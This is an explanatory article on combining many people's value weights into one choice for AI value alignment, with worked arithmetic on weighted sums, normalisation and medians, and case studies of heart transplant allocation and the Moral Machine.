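# Aggregating human value weights into choices over outcomes for AI value alignment

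## How weights and scores become a choice

Aggregating value weights means combining the importance that different people give to values, such as safety, liberty and nature, into one ranking of possible outcomes. The problem arises when one decision covers people who disagree. For example, a transplant authority runs one allocation policy for all its patients, a municipality adopts one energy plan, and an AI system with many users needs some way of acting for all of them. In AI research, this is part of value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values.

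McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers on value alignment published up to November 2023. Most dealt with alignment between two agents, and very few tried to combine the preferences of several people. The reviewers also argue that choosing a method of combination is itself a value judgement, because different methods plausibly favour different people. Simple arithmetic supports this argument, since with three people and three outcomes, modest changes to the method can make any of the outcomes win.

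An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns many people's weights, utilities or rankings into one choice, and the usual one is the weighted sum. Someone scores each outcome on each value, multiplies each score by that value's weight, and adds up the products. The method is much older than its use in AI. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues call it the canonical way to represent preferences over several attributes, citing 1970 work by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn and the textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. A UK government guide, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), sets out a version for civil servants ranking policy options.

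Weighted sums are appealing partly because they make the best outcome easier to find. Suppose people's preferences could take any form, as long as more of a good thing never made an outcome worse. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that finding the best outcome for even two people can then take a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. If preferences follow a weighted sum, known methods need a number of questions that grows only a little faster than the number of objectives.

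### Values, weights, scores and outcomes

McKinlay and colleagues read the literature as defining a value as a general, abstract standard from which people form goals in particular situations. Determining which of two outcomes someone prefers takes more than knowing that they value safety. It also requires a value score, which measures how well an outcome does on one value, and a value weight, which measures how much that value counts for the person relative to other values. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two separate in its formal definition of a person's "value system", which consists of a set of values, a set of alternatives, a table of scores and a list of weights that sum to 1. In its example of a group of friends choosing how to travel, the score measures how safe a private car is, and the weight measures how much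 safety matters.

An outcome is whatever the choice brings about, and how broadly it is defined affects which priorities can be scored. Flanigan and Si (2026) point out in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that some priorities apply only to a whole pattern of decisions. Someone who wants harm not to fall disproportionately on protected groups cannot say from a single case who should be spared, since the answer depends on what happens in the other cases. Such a priority can be scored sensibly only if the outcomes being compared are entire policies with their results, rather than single decisions.

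In a weighted sum, weights work as exchange rates between criteria. A person with a weight of 0.6 on safety and 0.3 on liberty would give up two points of liberty for one point of safety. This rate is meaningful only if a point is defined. The UK guide scores the worst option on each criterion 0 and the best 100, and it warns against setting weights by importance alone. In its example, safety matters a lot to someone buying a family car, but if all the cars under review are about equally safe, it should carry little weight in the choice. The guide therefore recommends "swing weighting", which asks people how much the difference between the worst and best options on each criterion matters to them. Survey answers about how important safety is don't measure this, so they shouldn't be used directly as weights in a weighted sum.

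### The weighted sum

Write wᵢⱼ for the weight that person i gives to value j, and sⱼ(x) for the score of outcome x on that value. Person i's utility for x, the number that the person's weights and scores give to the outcome, is

uᵢ(x) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · sⱼ(x)

where Σⱼ means "add up over all the values". The group total adds these utilities over people:

U(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ(x)

and the rule picks the outcome with the highest total.

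Suppose three people must choose among three outcomes, each scored out of 10 on safety, liberty and nature. Their weights on those values, in that order, are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for P1, (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for P2 and (0.1, 0, 0.9) for P3. Outcome A scores 8, 3 and 2, so P1's utility for it is 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.9.

| Outcome | Safety | Liberty | Nature | P1's utility | P2's utility | P3's utility | Group total |
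|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5.9 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 13.9 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 1 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 | 13.4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 8.4 | 15.6 |

C wins, although two of the three people rank it last. Moving from A to C lowers P1's and P2's utilities by a combined 4.1 points and raises P3's by 5.8. P3 cares almost only about nature, and the outcomes differ greatly on nature, so P3's utilities range over 7 points, compared with 2.3 for P1 and 2.6 for P2. Making each person's weights sum to 1 therefore doesn't give them equal influence on the result.

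There is a shortcut to the same answer. Instead of working out each person's utility, one can average the weights value by value, which gives roughly (0.40, 0.23, 0.37), and apply the averages to the scores once. The results are 4.63 for A, 4.47 for B and 5.20 for C, exactly a third of the group totals. This is no accident of the numbers. With n people, and w̄ⱼ for the average weight on value j,

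Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · sⱼ(x) = Σⱼ (Σᵢ wᵢⱼ) · sⱼ(x) = n · Σⱼ w̄ⱼ · sⱼ(x)

so the ranking by average weights and the ranking by added utilities always agree. Zilberstein and colleagues rely on this identity when they average their participants' weights and describe the result as maximising total welfare. Whether one ought to add utilities in the first place is a separate question, to which a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi offers one well-known answer.

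Weights are also rough estimates, so a small correction to them may reverse a narrow win. In the UK guide's worked example, four criteria carry weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent, and option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5. Moving five percentage points from each of the first and last criteria to the second puts C ahead, 83 to 82.5. The guide treats this sort of test as a required step, and suggests that the stakeholders discuss further when the top two options change places.

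### When averaging weights is not enough

The shortcut depends on everyone using the same scores, and people often don't. Among the four friends in Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues' example, one gives the private car 7 out of 7 for safety and another gives it 1. Average weights alone don't determine which friend's scores to multiply them by.

Averaging people's scores as well as their weights can lead a group to choose an outcome that every member likes less. Suppose one person cares only about safety and scores outcome X at 10 on safety and 0 on liberty. A second person cares only about liberty and scores X at 0 on safety and 10 on liberty. Both score outcome Y at 6 on both values. Each person gives X a utility of 10 and Y a utility of 6, so both prefer X. Averaging the weights and scores separately gives weights of (0.5, 0.5) and scores for X of (5, 5), so X gets 5 and Y gets 6. The group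 chooses Y because the averages lose the match between what each person cares about and where that person thinks X does well.

*The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) proves a similar general result for groups that form joint probabilities from their members' probabilities alone, and joint utilities from their members' utilities alone. If such a procedure respects unanimous beliefs and never selects an option when another would be better for some members and worse for none, then a single member must dictate the group's beliefs. The theorem is about probabilities, not value scores, so it does not carry over directly. Still, the two-person case is reason enough to use the safer order, computing each person's utility from that person's own weights and scores and then adding the utilities.

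Averaging the weights also fails when utilities are not linear in the weights. Suppose P2 in the main example refuses any outcome with a liberty score below 5 and gives it a utility of zero. The totals become 8.5 for A, 13.4 for B and 12.0 for C, so B wins, but averaging the weights still selects C. No list of weights can represent such a refusal. Diminishing returns, where each further point of safety adds less than the one before, are a milder case. The UK guide's simple version assumes linearity and leaves curves to a fuller analysis. If everyone shares the same curve, an analyst can apply it to the scores first and then average the weights as before. This does not work if the curves differ from person to person or if the worth of one value depends on another.

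### Uncertain outcomes

Real choices seldom lead to a known outcome. The standard extension multiplies the total for each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, which gives the expected value of an action:

EU(a) = Σₓ p(x | a) · U(x)

where p(x | a) is the probability of outcome x if one takes action a. Suppose C is the result of an ambitious plan that may fail, and failure means a score of 1 on all three values, for a group total of 3. With an 80 per cent chance of success the plan has an expected value of 0.8 × 15.6 + 0.2 × 3 = 13.08, which is less than the 13.9 that A would bring for certain. The plan beats A only if its chance of success exceeds about 87 per cent.

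Because the weighted sum is linear, applying the weights before or after averaging the scores over the possible outcomes gives the same result. Linearity also means that an even chance between 10 on every value and 0 on every value counts as exactly equal to a certain 5 on every value. Anyone who prefers the certain 5 needs a different utility function.

Maximising expected utility is the prevailing theory of how to choose means to given ends, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to the theory, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). The entry lists four main challenges: infinite or unbounded value, imprecise probabilities, aversion to risk, and goods that no common scale can compare. Flanigan and Si raise a version of the last challenge against weighted sums. They imagine someone who must decide whether a runaway trolley spares their own mother or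 a thousand strangers. Two strong priorities conflict, and the person may have no settled answer, but a weighted sum still picks a winner, which hides the conflict. Flanigan and Si's model keeps the priorities separate and lets people report that they are torn or indifferent. In their simulations, such reports considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn someone's preferences, which suggests that indecision carries information that a forced answer loses. Their model describes only one person and doesn't address how to combine the priorities of several people.

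### Normalisation

Multiplying all of one person's weights by ten doesn't change that person's ranking of outcomes, but it can change the group's. If P1 wrote (6, 3, 1) instead of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the totals would be 67.0, 65.6 and 48.0, and P1's favourite, A, would win. Any rule that adds scores across people therefore needs normalisation, which rescales each person's weights or utilities to a common size or range.

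There are several ways to normalize, and they are not interchangeable. Zilberstein and colleagues describe two for weights, which are to make the weights sum to 1 or to make their squares sum to 1. The two are equivalent for one person but not for a group, and the researchers note that aggregation requires a common choice. In the three-person example, weights that sum to 1 put C ahead of A by 15.6 to 13.9. Making the squares sum to 1 shrinks the lead to 20.1 against 19.9, because it makes concentrated weights like P3's smaller relative to spread-out ones.

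A third approach rescales utilities instead of weights, so that each person's worst outcome gets 0 and best outcome gets 1. B then wins with 1.96, A follows with 1.86 and C drops to 1.00. P3 still gives C the maximum score, but P3's wide range of utilities no longer counts for more than the narrower ranges of P1 and P2. The argument for this scaling is that it gives everyone the same maximum influence, but it also means that a person who barely minds which outcome occurs has as much influence as someone with a great deal at stake.

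### Truncation and the median

Truncation cuts off part of the input before the adding up. One can cap large weights, drop small ones, or remove extreme scores. The motive is usually to stop one value or one person from dominating, as with the limits that the video-rating platform Tournesol puts on any single rater's influence. Applied to the three people above, the main variants give these totals, which are comparable only within a row:

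| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 13.9 | 13.4 | 15.6 | C |
| Each weight capped at 0.5 | 12.3 | 12.5 | 11.7 | B |
| Capped, then each person's weights rescaled to sum to 1 | 14.07 | 13.76 | 15.27 | C |
| Capped, with the excess moved to the person's other values | 15.78 | 15.20 | 13.35 | A |
| Only each person's largest weight, counted as 1 | 18 | 11 | 15 | A |
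| Coordinate-wise median of the weights | 5.1 | 5.3 | 3.3 | B |

The cap at 0.5 lowers two weights. P3's weight on nature falls from 0.9 to 0.5, which takes 3.6 points from C because C scores 9 on nature. P1's weight on safety falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Together, the two cuts take 1.6 points from A and 0.9 from B, enough to put B in front. The cap also reduces some people's total weight, which its designer may not intend. P1's weights now sum to 0.9, P2's to 1.0 and P3's to only 0.6, so P3 has lost 40 per cent of the total weight each person started with. The result changes partly because the cap treats nature as less important and partly because it counts P3 as less than one person.

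Rescaling each person's capped weights to sum to 1 gives P3 the same total weight as everyone else again, and C wins again. It also undoes most of the cap, since P3's weight on nature rises to 0.83. Keeping both the cap and the sum of 1 requires moving the excess to the person's other values, in proportion to their existing weights. P3's excess of 0.4 then goes entirely to safety, because P3 gives liberty no weight. A wins under the new weights, (0.5, 0, 0.5), but these treat P3 as caring equally about safety and nature, which P3 does not. "Cap every weight at 0.5" therefore has three reasonable readings, and each leads to a different outcome.

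Keeping only each person's largest weight treats P1 and P2 as if they cared only about safety, where A does best. Liberty drops out because nobody puts it first, although it held almost a quarter of all the weight. B depends on liberty, so it falls to last place. Counting each surviving weight as 1 also favors A, because it doubles P2's weight on safety and hardly changes P3's weight on nature. If the surviving weights kept their original sizes, C would win with 11.4 against 10.6 for A. Dropping only weights of 0.1 or less also leaves C ahead.

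Removing extreme scores makes most sense when many people rate the same outcome and the highest and lowest ratings look unreliable. The three people here share one set of scores, so there are no extreme scores to remove, but one can trim their utilities in the same way. Discarding the highest and lowest utility for each outcome leaves 5.4 for A, 5.8 for B and 3.6 for C. This removes P3's 8.4 for C, whether it reflects a mistake, an exaggeration or a sincere and strong preference.

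The median, the middle number in an ordered list, takes that logic furthest. A coordinate-wise median uses the middle weight for each value separately. In the example it gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.1), and B wins. P3 could put any weight from 0.1 to 1 on nature without changing the result. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, study voters who each propose a division of a budget. They observe that a mean is easy to manipulate, because a voter who wants a 60–40 split can ask for 100–0 and pull the average closer to 60. The weighted sum has the same weakness. If P1 claims to care only about safety, the totals become 16.0, 12.6 and 15.0, and P1 gets A instead of C. For a related reason, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take a median over the weights of the people who rate an AI system's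 behaviour, since one dishonest rater can badly distort a rule that adds up utilities.

The median does not always protect against exaggeration. If P1 exaggerates in the same way, the median weight on liberty falls from 0.3 to 0, and A wins again, this time instead of B. Kleine Buening and colleagues obtain their guarantee by assuming that the system can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently, which is not possible when it must choose among three fixed outcomes.

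The median can also leave a large minority with nothing. Freeman and colleagues describe a hundred voters who want the whole budget for one project and ninety-nine who want it all for another. The median gives the first project everything, while the mean splits the budget almost evenly. They add that coordinate-wise medians generally don't sum to 1, which is a serious defect in a budget. This doesn't matter when the aim is only to rank outcomes, because dividing a single list of weights by its sum leaves the ranking unchanged.

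### Rankings instead of numbers

Some rules avoid the question of scale by using only the order in which people rank the options. The Borda count gives an option one point for each option that a voter ranks below it, then adds up the points from all voters. P1 ranks A above B above C, P2 ranks B above A above C, and P3 ranks C above A above B. A gets 4 points, B gets 3 and C gets 2, so C, which won the weighted sum, comes last. P1 prefers A to B by a tenth of a point and P3 prefers C to A by 5.8 points, but in the Borda count each preference is worth one point.

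*Lark* (2025), a decision system that uses language-model agents to propose strategies, applies a version in which each stakeholder's points carry an influence weight, on the grounds that the method requires no comparison of utilities between people. The weights bring back part of what the rankings left out, since someone still has to decide how much each stakeholder counts. The paper also calls the method robust to strategic manipulation, which is too strong. P2 can turn A's win into a three-way tie by ranking A last instead of second, and B would then win if the tie-break favoured it.

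## Heart transplants: averaging weights over outcomes

The US allocates adult donor hearts through a fixed order of 68 priority tiers based on medical urgency, blood type and distance from the donor. Within a tier, the patient who has waited longest comes first. Medical experts designed these rules without deriving them from stated weights. Zilberstein and colleagues instead ask people how much they value different results of the system, average the answers into one list of weights, and have a computer search for a policy that does well under those weights. Because the study covers every step from individual answers to a policy, readers can check how much the policy depends on the averaging.

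### Comparing patients or comparing outcomes

Earlier studies usually asked which patient should come first. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) studied kidney exchanges, in which patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. They first asked 100 online participants which patient attributes a policy should consider. Another 289 participants then judged all 28 pairs of eight patient profiles. Each profile combined an age of 30 or 70, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem.

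The researchers turned the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of fitting scores to pairwise comparisons. It gives each profile i a positive score pᵢ and sets the probability that a person picks i over j at

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, the same patient with cancer in remission scored 0.24, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer scored 0.003. These scores describe how predictably people choose one patient over another. A ratio of 1 to 0.24 means that people pick the first patient about four times in five, not that saving that patient is four times as important. Participants also never compared one patient with two. Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the highest-scoring solution of that size.

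Even as a tie-breaker, the scores had a large effect in simulations. The standard algorithm matched about 62 per cent of patients whatever their profile, while the new one matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one. But the results hardly changed when the researchers replaced the scores with almost equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, so the effect came almost entirely from the order of the profiles.

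The US already uses weights on patient attributes to allocate donated lungs. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US allocation rules, introduced a points score for lung candidates in March 2023. According to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), expected survival on the waiting list and expected survival after the transplant each made up 25 per cent of the available points. Priority for children and for people who had once donated an organ made up another 25 per cent, biological barriers to finding a match 15 per cent, and "placement efficiency", which depends on distance, 10 per cent. The review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reports that early analyses found higher transplant rates and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

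In November 2025 OPTN's board voted to raise the weight on placement efficiency by half, to 15 per cent, and to shrink the other weights in proportion. Lungs were increasingly going to patients out of the official order, and the board hoped that shorter distances would make the order easier to follow. The board also replaced the formula that turns distance into points, which made more difference than the change in weight. Under the old formulas, a candidate 1,000 nautical miles from the donor received about 1.25 points fewer than one 400 miles away. Under the new formula the difference is 9 points, about seven times as large.

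The change took effect in May 2026 and expires after twelve months unless the board adopts or replaces it. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, says the medical experts on OPTN's lung committee opposed it unanimously. The directors of a Florida transplant programme warned in a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* that older patients with scarred lungs, who may need organs from further away, could receive fewer offers.

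OPTN is preparing a similar score for hearts. *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024* (OPTN, 2024) reports a public exercise with 702 responses, in which people compared two attributes at a time and judged which mattered more, all else being equal. OPTN (2022) had run the same kind of exercise for kidneys, with 431 participants. In the heart exercise, medical urgency received 37.4 per cent of the weight, being a child 23.7 per cent, having once donated an organ 14.1 per cent, good expected results after the transplant about 6 per cent and nearness to the donor about 3 per cent. The questions didn't state how large a difference in each attribute was at stake, so they measured importance in the abstract, which the UK government's guide warns against. The results don't bind OPTN's heart committee, and some of its members already thought that nearness might need a higher weight.

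Zilberstein and colleagues argue that such questions confuse means with ends. Extra points for nearby patients are part of a mechanism, and anyone weighing nearness against urgency has to guess how those points would affect deaths, waiting times and fairness over thousands of transplants. The researchers ask about these results and leave the mechanism to an optimisation program. Their approach also suits the priorities that Flanigan and Si describe, such as a fair transplant rate for poor communities, which apply only to a whole pattern of decisions.

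The approach can miss priorities about what a particular patient is owed. In the OPTN heart exercise, children and earlier organ donors together received almost 38 per cent of the weight. Neither group appears among the six objectives of the heart study, whose simulation covers only adults. The researchers could add a transplant rate for earlier donors as a seventh objective, but someone would have to think of it before the questions start.

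### Six objectives on one screen

The six objectives came out of discussions with clinical experts and earlier research. Two need some explanation. Life years gained are the extra years that a recipient is projected to live compared with staying on the waiting list. Patients count as hard to match if they have blood type O or antibodies against more than half of potential donors. Each question shows two imaginary results of the whole system side by side, as in this example from the study:

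| Objective | Scale, worst to best | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 5 to 22 | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| One-year survival of waiting patients who get no transplant | 50% to 100% | 53.5% | 67.4% |
| Patients transplanted within a year of listing | 40% to 100% | 77.1% | 75.2% |
| Transplant rate, patients from disadvantaged communities | 20% to 80% | 62.6% | 57.2% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 20% to 80% | 26.0% | 26.8% |
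| Miles travelled per donor heart | 1,000 to 0 | 854 | 805 |

The screen also shows the rates as yearly numbers. Option B would mean 692 fewer deaths on the waiting list, but 95 fewer transplants within a year of listing and 55 fewer for patients from disadvantaged communities. The participant can choose A, B or "too close to call", and can explain the answer in writing.

Each result is converted, out of participants' sight, to a score between 0 and 1 on its scale. The squares of each option's six scores must add up to 1, so that neither option is better on everything. The options don't have to be achievable, which keeps the weights usable if medicine or the supply of donors changes, but also means that people judge some unrealistic systems. For example, both options above have far lower survival on the waiting list than the roughly 87 per cent that every policy in the study's simulation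 reaches.

### Finding one person's weights

Rescaling a person's weights doesn't change any of their answers, so the algorithm only has to find the ratios between the weights. It does this in two phases.

In the first phase, the algorithm starts with every possible list of weights that sums to 1, and guesses equal weights first. It constructs two options that would tie under the current guess and that differ where the remaining uncertainty is greatest. The participant's answer rules out all the weights that would have implied the opposite choice. The algorithm then moves its guess to the middle of the remaining weights and asks again, up to 30 times.

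The first phase narrows the possible weights quickly but can stall before they are precise enough. The second phase searches for the participant's favourite option. Among all options whose squared scores add up to 1, the favourite has scores proportional to the participant's weights, so finding it reveals the weights. The algorithm begins with millions of candidate options, keeps those that the first phase has not ruled out, and draws a small sample. The participant ranks the sample through pairwise comparisons. The algorithm then deletes every candidate that could not beat the current favourite under any weights consistent with the answers so far. It repeats this process until few candidates are left, and the participant picks the winner in a final set of comparisons.

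If people answer without error, the result is guaranteed to be within a chosen distance of their true weights. The study set this distance at 0.05 for lists of weights scaled to length 1. In simulations, the second phase alone needed more than 100 questions at high precision, while the first phase alone needed up to about 50 and the combination needed fewer. A recent rival method needed about as many questions as the combination, but the combination had 30 per cent less error when the simulated answers were noisy.

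Twenty-six people completed the real survey, answering between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. Another 22 gave up after an average of 8.3 questions, and the researchers excluded them. The final weights therefore don't reflect almost half of the people who started, and these people may differ from those who had the patience or interest to finish.

### How well the weights predict choices

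The researchers then tested the weights by asking each participant ten more questions, chosen at random. A participant's own weighted sum predicted 75.8 per cent of these answers. An answer of "too close to call" counted as an error unless the two utilities were equal. Excluding the 12 "too close to call" answers, accuracy was 80.0 per cent.

The researchers also report accuracy with a margin for error, counting a prediction as correct if the participant's choice was at most 0.1 worse in predicted utility. Accuracy then rises to 91.2 per cent, or 93.6 per cent without the undecided answers. This margin is generous, because the study's optimised policy beats the current one by only 0.133 on the same scale.

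A weighted sum can't represent thresholds or priorities that depend on one another, but people might express these in words. The researchers therefore gave three language models the past answers and written explanations of the 13 participants who had written explanations, and asked the models to predict each person's ten test answers. The models got between 64.6 and 73.1 per cent right. With help from the fitted weights, the best result was 79.2 per cent, compared with 82.3 per cent for the weighted sum alone, a difference of about four of the 130 test answers. These results give no reason to replace the weighted sum, but the test was too small to rule out that people's preferences have a more complicated form, and two of the three models were small.

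### From average weights to a policy

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the 26 lists of weights and used the result as the goal for a new policy. They first computed the best possible allocation for January to March 2019, given advance knowledge of which donors and patients would appear. They then trained a neural network to imitate those choices without that knowledge, and tested it in a simulation based on real records from April to December 2019. The table compares the network with current policy, a simple policy that always picks the patient predicted to gain the most life years, and allocation with perfect foresight.

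| Objective | Mean weight (standard deviation) | Current policy | Most life years | Optimised policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 0.37 (0.17) | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Waiting-list survival | 0.28 (0.20) | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplanted within a year | 0.12 (0.09) | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 (0.08) | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
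| Rate, hard-to-match patients | 0.10 (0.16) | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per donor heart | 0.04 (0.04) | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility under the mean weights | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of perfect foresight | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The optimised policy does better than current policy on everything except distance, where hearts travel 20 per cent further. This counts for little because the weight of 0.04 on distance covers the whole scale of 1,000 miles, while the weight of 0.37 on life years covers a scale of 17 years. At those rates, one extra life year per donor is worth about 540 extra miles. The extra travel lowers the optimised policy's utility by 0.005, and the extra life years raise it by 0.121.

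A weighted sum also penalizes every mile equally, although a donor heart lasts less than four hours outside the body and the risk of losing it grows on long journeys. The weights don't make longer travel inevitable, however, because the average distance falls to 322 miles with perfect foresight. Much of the travel seems to come from not knowing where the next donor will be.

About nine-tenths of the gain over current policy comes from life years alone. Survival on the waiting list has the second-largest weight but adds almost nothing, because it barely differs between the policies. The simple life-years policy therefore achieves most of the gain, and optimising for all six objectives mainly adds transplants for disadvantaged and hard-to-match patients. The life-year figures are predictions, since nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived with a heart that went to someone else.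 Both new policies choose patients partly by predicted life years, so prediction errors could make these policies look better than they are.

The shares of 0.66 and 0.95 are ratios of utilities, so they depend on where each scale has its zero. Applying the mean weights to the table reproduces the reported utilities to within 0.001 if distance counts as a penalty running from 0 to −1, but the study describes all its scores as running from 0 to 1. Scoring distance that way adds 0.04 to every total and raises current policy's share from 0.66 to 0.69 without any change in preferences. The shift doesn't affect how much of the gap between current policy and perfect foresight a new policy closes. The optimised policy closes about 84 per cent of that gap, and the life-years policy about 77 per cent.

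### The choice of normalisation

Averaging people's weights maximises the sum of their utilities, whatever those weights are, but pairwise answers show only the ratios between each person's weights. Someone who cares intensely about heart allocation and someone who hardly cares will give the same answers if their weights have the same ratios. The researchers therefore have to choose the scale of each person's weights, which determines how much that person's utility counts in the total.

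In their appendix, Zilberstein and colleagues define the average over lists scaled to Euclidean length 1, so that the squares of the weights sum to 1. The mean weights in their results sum to 1 instead, and they don't specify whether they rescaled the weights before or after averaging. The order matters because scaling to length 1 gives a person with equal weights on all six objectives a total weight of 2.45, and a person who cares about only one objective a total of 1. Rescaling each person's weights to sum to 1 before averaging would give both people the same total.

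In the earlier example with three people, scaling to length 1 leaves C, P3's favourite, only just ahead of A. If P3 then moves just 0.05 of weight from nature to safety, the two normalisations choose different outcomes:

| P3's weights on safety, liberty and nature | Normalisation | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0, 0.9) | Weights sum to 1 | 13.90 | 13.40 | 15.60 | C, by 12% |
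| (0.1, 0, 0.9) | Length 1 | 19.90 | 19.66 | 20.14 | C, by 1% |
| (0.15, 0, 0.85) | Weights sum to 1 | 14.20 | 13.60 | 15.30 | C, by 8% |
| (0.15, 0, 0.85) | Length 1 | 20.39 | 19.97 | 20.25 | A, by 1% |

A shift of this size is only slightly larger than the error the heart study's algorithm tolerates. The mean is "welfare-maximising" under either normalisation, but which outcome maximises welfare can depend on the normalisation.

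For hearts, the comparison with current policy doesn't depend much on how the weights are averaged. The optimised policy is better on five of the six objectives, all but distance, so almost any average of the participants' weights would favour it. Current policy could be preferable only for someone who gave distance more than 2.7 times as much weight as life years, and the mean weight on distance is about a ninth of that on life years. Normalisation could matter more for the design of the new policy. Optimising for a different average might produce more transplants for hard-to-match patients and fewer life years. The study optimises for only one average, so it doesn't show how much the policy would change.

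### Whose weights, and for how long

The researchers recruited 26 participants from academic communities, of whom 14 held doctorates, 16 were 35 or younger, and 15 lived in the north-east of the US. The paper points out that 26 is comparable to the number of large US transplant centres, but the respondents did not represent those centres. The mean is a rough estimate even for similar academics, because these standard deviations give the weights on life years and on waiting-list survival a standard error of 0.03 to 0.04 each.

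Evidence is mixed on whether other groups might give quite different weights. In the OPTN heart exercise, patients, the general public and several kinds of transplant professionals all ranked the attributes in the same order and gave them similar percentages. In the liver exercise, patients and hospital professionals had different priorities. The form of the question may matter as much as the sample. Good results after a transplant received about 6 per cent of the weight when one survey presented them as an attribute of a patient, while life years gained received 37 per cent when another presented them as a result of the system. The two surveys had different respondents and wording, so one can't tell how much of the gap comes from either.

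The participants also disagreed more than the mean weights suggest. For hard-to-match patients, the standard deviation of 0.16 is larger than the mean of 0.10. Since weights can't be negative, a few participants must have given these patients large weights while most gave them small ones. The mean describes neither group well, and the median would probably be lower. Averaging can also be unfair to a minority whose members agree with one another, a problem that is easier to study in larger samples.

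All of this assumes that each person has a stable set of weights. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption by asking people to choose between kidney patients. Participants judged the same cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and only the order of the cases changed. In the larger of the two studies, participants almost never changed their minds about easy cases, where one patient was the obvious choice. On controversial cases, they departed from their usual answer about 10 to 18 per cent of the time across the two studies.

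Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the test with 404 people over three to five sessions. Answers to repeated cases changed 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when a case involved more trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Models of the same person differed more the further apart the sessions were, although the trend was modest. For 153 participants, both the answers and the models were relatively unstable. Models trained on these people's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than models of the 147 most stable participants.

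These findings make the heart study's 80 per cent accuracy look better. If people contradict themselves on about one hard question in six, no model can predict all their answers, and some of the errors are not evidence against the weighted sum. The comparison is approximate because the kidney studies asked about patients and the heart study asked about whole systems. The heart study reports no repeat session, which would have shown how many errors came from inconsistent answers and how many from a poorly fitting model.

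Averaging partly cancels out random inconsistency, though less so with 26 people than with thousands, but it doesn't cancel out a systematic shift. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, about half the participants came to rely on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, which would make the early weights the better guide, or working out what they really thought, which would make the later ones better. We can't tell which from the choices alone. The effect of the shift would also depend on the normalisation, because people whose weights become more concentrated lose total weight when lists are scaled to length 1 but keep it when lists are scaled to sum to 1.

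## The Moral Machine: averaging the weights of 1.3 million people

The heart study averaged the weights of 26 people, while an earlier system averaged those of 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, an MIT website built to learn how people judge dilemmas involving self-driving cars. The site shows a car whose brakes have failed and asks which of two groups the car should sacrifice, such as its passengers or pedestrians crossing on a red light. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used the answers to build a system that makes these choices. They intended it as a last resort, for cases in which every technical way of avoiding harm had failed and the law gave no answer.

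### From crash dilemmas to one set of weights

The first of the system's four steps is to collect comparisons. The dataset held 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. The researchers described each outcome by 23 features: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, the number of victims of each of 20 kinds (including pregnant women, male athletes, female doctors and dogs), and the total number of victims. The weights therefore apply to facts about a crash, not to general values such as safety, and they can be negative.

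The second step fits a list of weights, or weight vector, to each person's answers. The model assumes that a person's utility for an outcome is a weighted sum of its features plus some random noise. If w is the person's weight vector and x and z are the features of two outcomes, the probability of choosing x is

P(x over z) = Φ(w · (x − z))

Here w · (x − z) is the difference between the two weighted sums, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, and a difference of 1 gives 84 per cent. The algorithm picks the weights that make the person's actual answers most likely.

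In the third step, the system averages all the voters' vectors, feature by feature, into a single model. It does this in advance because a car has only a split second to decide, which is too short to run a million models. Ideally, the single model would reproduce the whole spread of rankings among the voters, but the researchers knew of no simple way to compute such a model. They matched the voters' average utilities instead, and proved that the plain mean of the vectors does this best.

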